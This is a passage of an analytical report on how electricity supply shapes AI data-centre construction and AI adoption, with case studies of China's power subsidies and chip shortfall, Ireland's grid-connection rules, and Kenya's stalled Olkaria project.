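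So far, power has limited when and where companies can open data centres more than how many they can afford to build. That could change if demand keeps growing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the spare capacity on American grids to run out by 2027, with only about 15 gigawatts of dependable new supply arriving each year.

SpaceX is planning a larger site, Colossus 3, which would use up to 6 gigawatts in Cochise County, Arizona. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the company cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades and may use gas turbines until enough grid power is available. That is $0.6 billion in upgrades per gigawatt, slightly less than the cost of leaving a finished gigawatt idle for a month.

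## China, Ireland and Kenya: how electricity affects where AI spreads

People can use AI far from the data centres that run it, because questions and answers travel by cable. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The United States, whose data centres use a little under half of the world's data-centre electricity, came 21st at 31.3%. Ireland, which has severely restricted new data centres since 2021, came fourth at 48.4%. The estimates start from activity on Microsoft's own platforms, so small differences between countries mean little, but the gap between these two is large, at about 17 percentage points.

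A user needs a device, a way to charge it and a connection. A phone battery holds 15 to 20 Wh, so charging a phone takes more electricity than 60 median Gemini prompts use in Google's data centres. A distant data centre adds little delay. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip over a 10,000-kilometre cable takes a tenth of a second, while the model may take several seconds to write its answer. A coding agent that calls the model a hundred times would lose ten seconds over a session.

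### China: enough power, too few advanced chips

China's generating capacity grew 14.6% in 2024 to about 3,350 gigawatts, according to its National Energy Administration. Most of the 427 gigawatts added were wind and solar, which reach full output only part of the time. Even at an average of a fifth of full output, the year's additions would supply 85 gigawatts, more than the US government report's projection of 74 gigawatts for all American data centres in 2030. Chinese factories, cars and homes also need more power each year, so only part of this is available for AI.

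China lacks advanced chips, but Trivium China (2025), a research firm, calls cheap and abundant power one of the country's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure. China also gets very little of its electricity from gas, so the Hormuz closure threatened its power prices much less than those of Japan or South Korea.

Much of China's power is far from its big cities. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes a national project under which data centres in central and western China take work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup storage, while eastern sites keep the time-sensitive services. Inner Mongolia encourages developers to pair data centres with renewable power. Guangdong, on the crowded southern coast, has moved some of its data centres under the sea to save on cooling.

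In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that local governments in China had increased subsidies that cut some large data centres' power bills by up to half. According to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025), Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips two months earlier, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent faced higher electricity costs because the Chinese replacements are less efficient. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer the discounts only to sites that use approved Chinese chips, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* adds that provinces also compete for large projects by offering cash. All three articles retell the *Financial Times* report, so they add little independent evidence.

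### How far cheap power makes up for a weaker chip

A chip that needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same computation costs the same to power only if electricity is 60% cheaper.

Estimates of the efficiency gap between Chinese and Nvidia chips depend on which Nvidia chip is used for comparison. TechChannel News reports that Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more power than the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. SemiAnalysis compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the system in Epoch AI's cost model. Huawei's system uses more than four times the power and 2.5 times the energy per unit of computation, according to figures in AIgazine's *China subsidizes AI power costs to boost chip industry*.

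| Energy per computation, compared with Nvidia | Price cut needed to break even | Electricity cost after a 50% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (H20, low estimate) | 23% | 35% lower |
| 1.5 times (H20, high estimate) | 33% | 25% lower |
| 2.5 times (GB200 NVL72) | 60% | 25% higher |

The table treats the H20 figures as energy for the same amount of work, though TechChannel News does not make clear that they are. If they are, the largest discount more than offsets the extra electricity cost to a Chinese company of giving up the H20. It does not quite close the gap with the best American systems, unless Chinese power was already cheaper before the subsidy. A CloudMatrix site would match the electricity cost of an American site paying 8.34 cents per kWh if it paid 3.3 cents after the discount, equivalent to 6.7 cents before it.

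Either way, electricity is a small part of the cost. It accounts for $7 of every $100 spent on Epoch AI's American site. Chips that need 2.5 times the energy would raise that to $17.50, or to $8.75 if electricity were half the price. They would add more to the cost of the building, because its size, cooling and electrical equipment depend on how much power the computers draw. The building accounts for about $19 of the $100, which would rise to about $47.50 if it had to be scaled up 2.5 times. Construction is probably cheaper in China, but an electricity discount doesn't reduce this cost.

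Plentiful power helps Chinese companies mainly by letting them use large numbers of weaker chips. Matching the computing power of a one-gigawatt site full of Nvidia GB200 systems would take 2.5 gigawatts of Huawei CloudMatrix systems. It would also take about 3.3 Huawei chips for every Nvidia GPU, since Huawei's system uses 384 chips to do about 1.6 times the work of Nvidia's 72. China can supply the extra electricity far more easily than the extra chips, so chips rather than energy seem to limit how much AI computing it can build.

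### Does power explain the low prices of Chinese models?

Electricity made up about half a percent of the list price of Hausfather's agent tokens, and at most 3% or 4% of the price paid for agents' tokens on OpenRouter in November. Free electricity would let a Chinese competitor undercut those prices by no more than that. If a Chinese model sells for a fifth of an American model's price, almost all of the difference must come from something other than electricity.

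Many Chinese models are also open, so companies elsewhere can download them and run them on American or European electricity. When those companies also charge low prices, Chinese electricity cannot be the reason.

The design of the models is a better explanation. Mixture-of-experts models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B A3B use much less energy per token than dense models of similar size, and presumably save chip time too, which costs much more than the energy. Some of these models were also cheap to train. At DeepSeek V3's 3 megawatts, 60 days of training would use 4.3 GWh, worth $360,000 at the American price, so halving the electricity price would save only $180,000. Customers can also buy the same open model from different providers, which leaves each provider little room for profit.

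Cheap power could still lower prices indirectly if it lets Chinese operators open sites sooner and keep old chips running longer, since both add to the supply of computing. A shortage of good chips pushes prices up. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which effect is larger.

### Ireland: a small grid with many data centres

Irish data centres used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. That was more than all urban households used. Data centres accounted for over three quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use over the decade. Many data centres run ordinary cloud services, so these figures cover more than AI.

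| Year | Data centres' use | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 GWh | 5% |
| 2018 | 2,182 GWh | 8% |
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 21% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 23% |

These electricity totals are small by current American standards. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site would use 7,090 GWh a year, almost as much as all of Ireland's data centres combined.

Peak demand on the island of Ireland is about 7.5 gigawatts, and no alternating-current line links its grid to the rest of Europe. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), by the Irish transmission grid operator EirGrid, explains that some data centres protect themselves from voltage dips by suddenly drawing less power, and the imbalance disturbs the frequency across the entire system. It warns that the oscillating demand of AI data centres could add to the risk. Swings of 10 to 20 megawatts, like those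 at xAI's site in Memphis, would be much harder to absorb on such a small, isolated grid.

EirGrid restricted new data centre connections around Dublin in 2021 out of concern about blackouts. That November, the national regulator told grid operators to offer a connection only where it suited the system. The regulator denied that this was a moratorium, but according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the criteria were so strict that they had the same effect. New gas connections stopped the next year.

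Irish data centres' electricity use rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025 despite the limit on new connections, because companies that already had contracts kept filling their sites. EirGrid has contracts for 2 gigawatts, but the data centres drew an average of only 0.87 gigawatts in 2025. Such a limit therefore takes years to affect consumption, although annual growth slowed from 32% in 2021 to 10% in 2025.

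Grid upgrades added roughly €100 to the average Irish family's bills in 2024, and data centre developers reserved most of the new capacity, according to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans*. AlgorithmWatch campaigns on the social effects of technology, and its figure includes upgrades that also serve other customers.

### The rules since December 2025

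The regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), replaced the 2021 criteria in December 2025. A new data centre must provide generators or storage, on site or nearby, that match the capacity of the connection it requests and sell electricity into the wholesale market. Within six years, at least 80% of its annual demand must also come from new Irish renewable projects, excluding those that already receive state support. The new criteria apply to connections above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

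The cost would be noticeable for a 100-megawatt site but not prohibitive. At the prices of American gas engines and turbines, matching generators would cost $170 million to $200 million, around 5% of the cost of the site and its computers. If the site ran like Epoch AI's, it would use about 710 GWh a year. Supplying 80% of that from wind turbines that average 30% of full output would require about 215 megawatts of capacity. The developer could sell the wind power or buy it under contract, and much of that investment would therefore earn its own return.

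A new data centre has to bring generation, but Dublin's grid cannot take more of the conventional generators that developers would normally use. When a cable or line fails, every nearby generator feeds current into the fault until a circuit breaker interrupts it. In parts of Dublin, these currents are already close to or above what the breakers can handle, so EirGrid cannot connect more generators until it has built new 400-kilovolt lines. This is why KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* can describe the policy as the end of a blanket moratorium in Dublin while EirGrid still calls the area "fully constrained".

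EirGrid thinks it could connect 50 to 100 megawatts of new data centres in each of the Galway, Limerick and Cork areas, though probably not before the mid-2030s. Developers have expressed interest in another 6 gigawatts. However much they paid per kWh, the grid could supply at most a twentieth of that in the next decade.

Building has already slowed in Dublin. The city added 11.4 of the 194 megawatts of new capacity in Europe's five main data centre cities in the first half of 2026, according to Thorpe's *EMEA data centre mid-year 2026 report*, published by the property consultancy JLL. Dublin has 15% of the cities' existing capacity but added only 6% of the new capacity, according to The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026). Paris, which has plenty of nuclear power nearby, added 72.5 megawatts. Thorpe concludes that the Irish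 rules are redirecting investment to other regions of the country rather than releasing it.

The industry has complained for years that the limits drive projects abroad, for example in The Irish Times' *data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries says industry group* (2024). JLL's figures support the claim, though companies that want connections have an interest in making it. The rules also face opposition on climate grounds. In November 2026 the CRU denied in the High Court that it had breached climate law by allowing new connections, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

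Forecasts for Ireland vary as widely as those for the United States. EirGrid projects that data centres will take 31% of national demand by 2034, counting only sites already under contract. A parliamentary committee heard a figure of about 35% for 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026). A government-backed policy allows for another 5.8 gigawatts by 2040. Hannah Daly, an energy researcher at University College Cork, points out in The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed power usage of entire country* (2026) that this number came from consulting interested parties and is not a forecast of demand.

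None of this seems to have reduced Irish people's access to AI. The share who use it rose from 44.6% in the second half of 2025 to 48.4% in early 2026, and an answer from London or Paris arrives only a few milliseconds later than one from Dublin. Of the three countries, Ireland is the clearest case of electricity limiting construction, because of the grid's capacity rather than the price of power. Ireland mainly loses jobs, tax and investment as a result.

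### Kenya: the stalled project at Olkaria

In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a data centre at Olkaria, in Kenya's Rift Valley, where power stations run on underground steam. The investment of more than $1 billion was meant to support a new East African region for Microsoft's cloud service. By June 2026 the plan had run into difficulties over power, policy and public interest, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). In September it was still Microsoft's "most stalled African project", according to Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026).

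Scale was part of the difficulty, since G42 had talked of starting with 100 megawatts and eventually reaching one gigawatt, while peak demand on the entire Kenyan grid was about 2.4 gigawatts in 2025. Geothermal stations run day and night, which suits a data centre, but the power they supply to one is no longer available to other customers unless somebody drills new wells. In *Kenya's dilemma in balancing power shortages, UN green goals*, Kajilwa describes a country trying to attract data centres while it is short of power.

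In Kenya, a high electricity price would matter less than the shortage of electricity. If power cost twice as much as in Epoch AI's model, a site's yearly cost would rise by 7%. Unreliable supply would add the cost of backup generators and idle equipment.

Finance is a larger obstacle than the price of power. A fully equipped AI site costs about $38 million per megawatt in Epoch AI's figures, so $1 billion buys 26 megawatts, although a site with ordinary cloud servers would cost less. Investors may also demand a higher return in Kenya than in the United States. Under the annualised-cost formula, raising the required return from 8% to an illustrative 15% adds about 22% to a site's yearly cost, three times the effect of doubling the electricity price. Chips cost the same in dollars everywhere, so high financing costs are a heavy burden for any country that has to import them.

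Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company, has proposed an AI data centre in Mombasa that would run entirely on its own power (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). It is unclear what the $1.5 billion would buy, because *Greek's Amaco partners with US firm for planned Kenya data centre* (Wanzala) attaches the same sum to a power system that Amaco would build with the American manufacturer GE Vernova. That sum would pay for a complete AI site of about 40 megawatts. It could instead pay for a 300-megawatt power plant, but the rest of the site would then need around $10 billion more.

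Kenya's position is typical of the continent. Africa has 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).

### What keeps people from using AI

Kenyans can already use the main AI services through phones and computers connected to data centres abroad, but it is difficult to measure how many do. Microsoft lacks the data to estimate AI use in many sub-Saharan countries directly, so it gives them their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Comparing richer and poorer countries as groups is more useful.

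| Share of population, early 2026 report | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Has access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used generative AI (working age) | 27.5% | 15.4% |

About one person in nine in the Global South has no electricity, and one in three is not online. If AI use rose in proportion to access, raising electricity access to the northern level would lift use in the South from 15.4% to 17%, closing about an eighth of the gap with the North. Doing the same for internet use would lift it to 21.1%, closing nearly half the gap. The calculation is crude, because people without power are also likely to be poor and offline, and because the access figures include homes with frequent power cuts. It still suggests that electricity is one of the smaller barriers overall, though it is the first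 barrier for a village without a supply.

The gap is also widening. By the second quarter of 2026, use had reached 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to Microsoft figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026).

Income affects the spread of AI in Kenya more than the energy used by AI services does. Kenya's economic output per person is a little over $2,000 a year, so a $20 monthly subscription would cost about 11% of that. The electricity for 20 median Gemini prompts a day costs about 15 cents a year at the American price. No plausible change in power prices would make the subscription affordable, but anyone who has a phone and can pay for data can already afford a free service.

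Data charges are a barrier to getting online, but AI text answers add little to them. An answer of 375 words takes up about two kilobytes. Even if the app used 20 times that much data to deliver each answer, a gigabyte would be enough for more than 20,000 answers. Images, voice and video use far more data.

Better language support can increase AI use quickly. Microsoft credits much of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle local languages better, and South Korean use jumped after OpenAI released a model with much stronger Korean. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, use then rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea and from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan, even though both countries rely heavily on gas for electricity and the Hormuz closure had just made gas much more expensive. Kenyans may also benefit from better language support, since Swahili is one of the 14 languages in the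 test Microsoft uses to track models' progress.

### Does a country need its own data centres?

A local data centre makes little difference to price or delay for most users. Developers generally pay the same list price per token in Nairobi as in Dublin, and an extra delay of a tenth of a second is hard to notice in a written answer. The delay would matter more for live voice conversation or for controlling machines. A country with few undersea cables could also lose access to AI services hosted abroad when one breaks.

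Control over data is a stronger reason for building data centres locally. A hospital or court may have to keep its records in the country, and foreign governments can demand data from companies under their jurisdiction. But a local data centre can still be under foreign control. American companies own many of Ireland's data centres, and the Olkaria project would have depended on an American company and an Emirati one.

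Running sensitive AI work within a country takes much less power than hosting a cloud region. In full batches, Qwen 3 32B could write a million conversational answers a day with about 64 kWh, or a constant 2.7 kilowatts, including data-centre overhead. A single B200 could do nearly all of the work. Real traffic is uneven, so an operator would need several times as much equipment, but a data centre of ordinary size could easily house it. Nairobi already has such data centres, and the American company Digital Realty is expanding there, according to Maina's *Firm bolsters East Africa's tech hub with data centre*. A Kenyan ministry could run an open model in one of them today if it could pay for the chips and staff, but it would have to do without the leading closed models.
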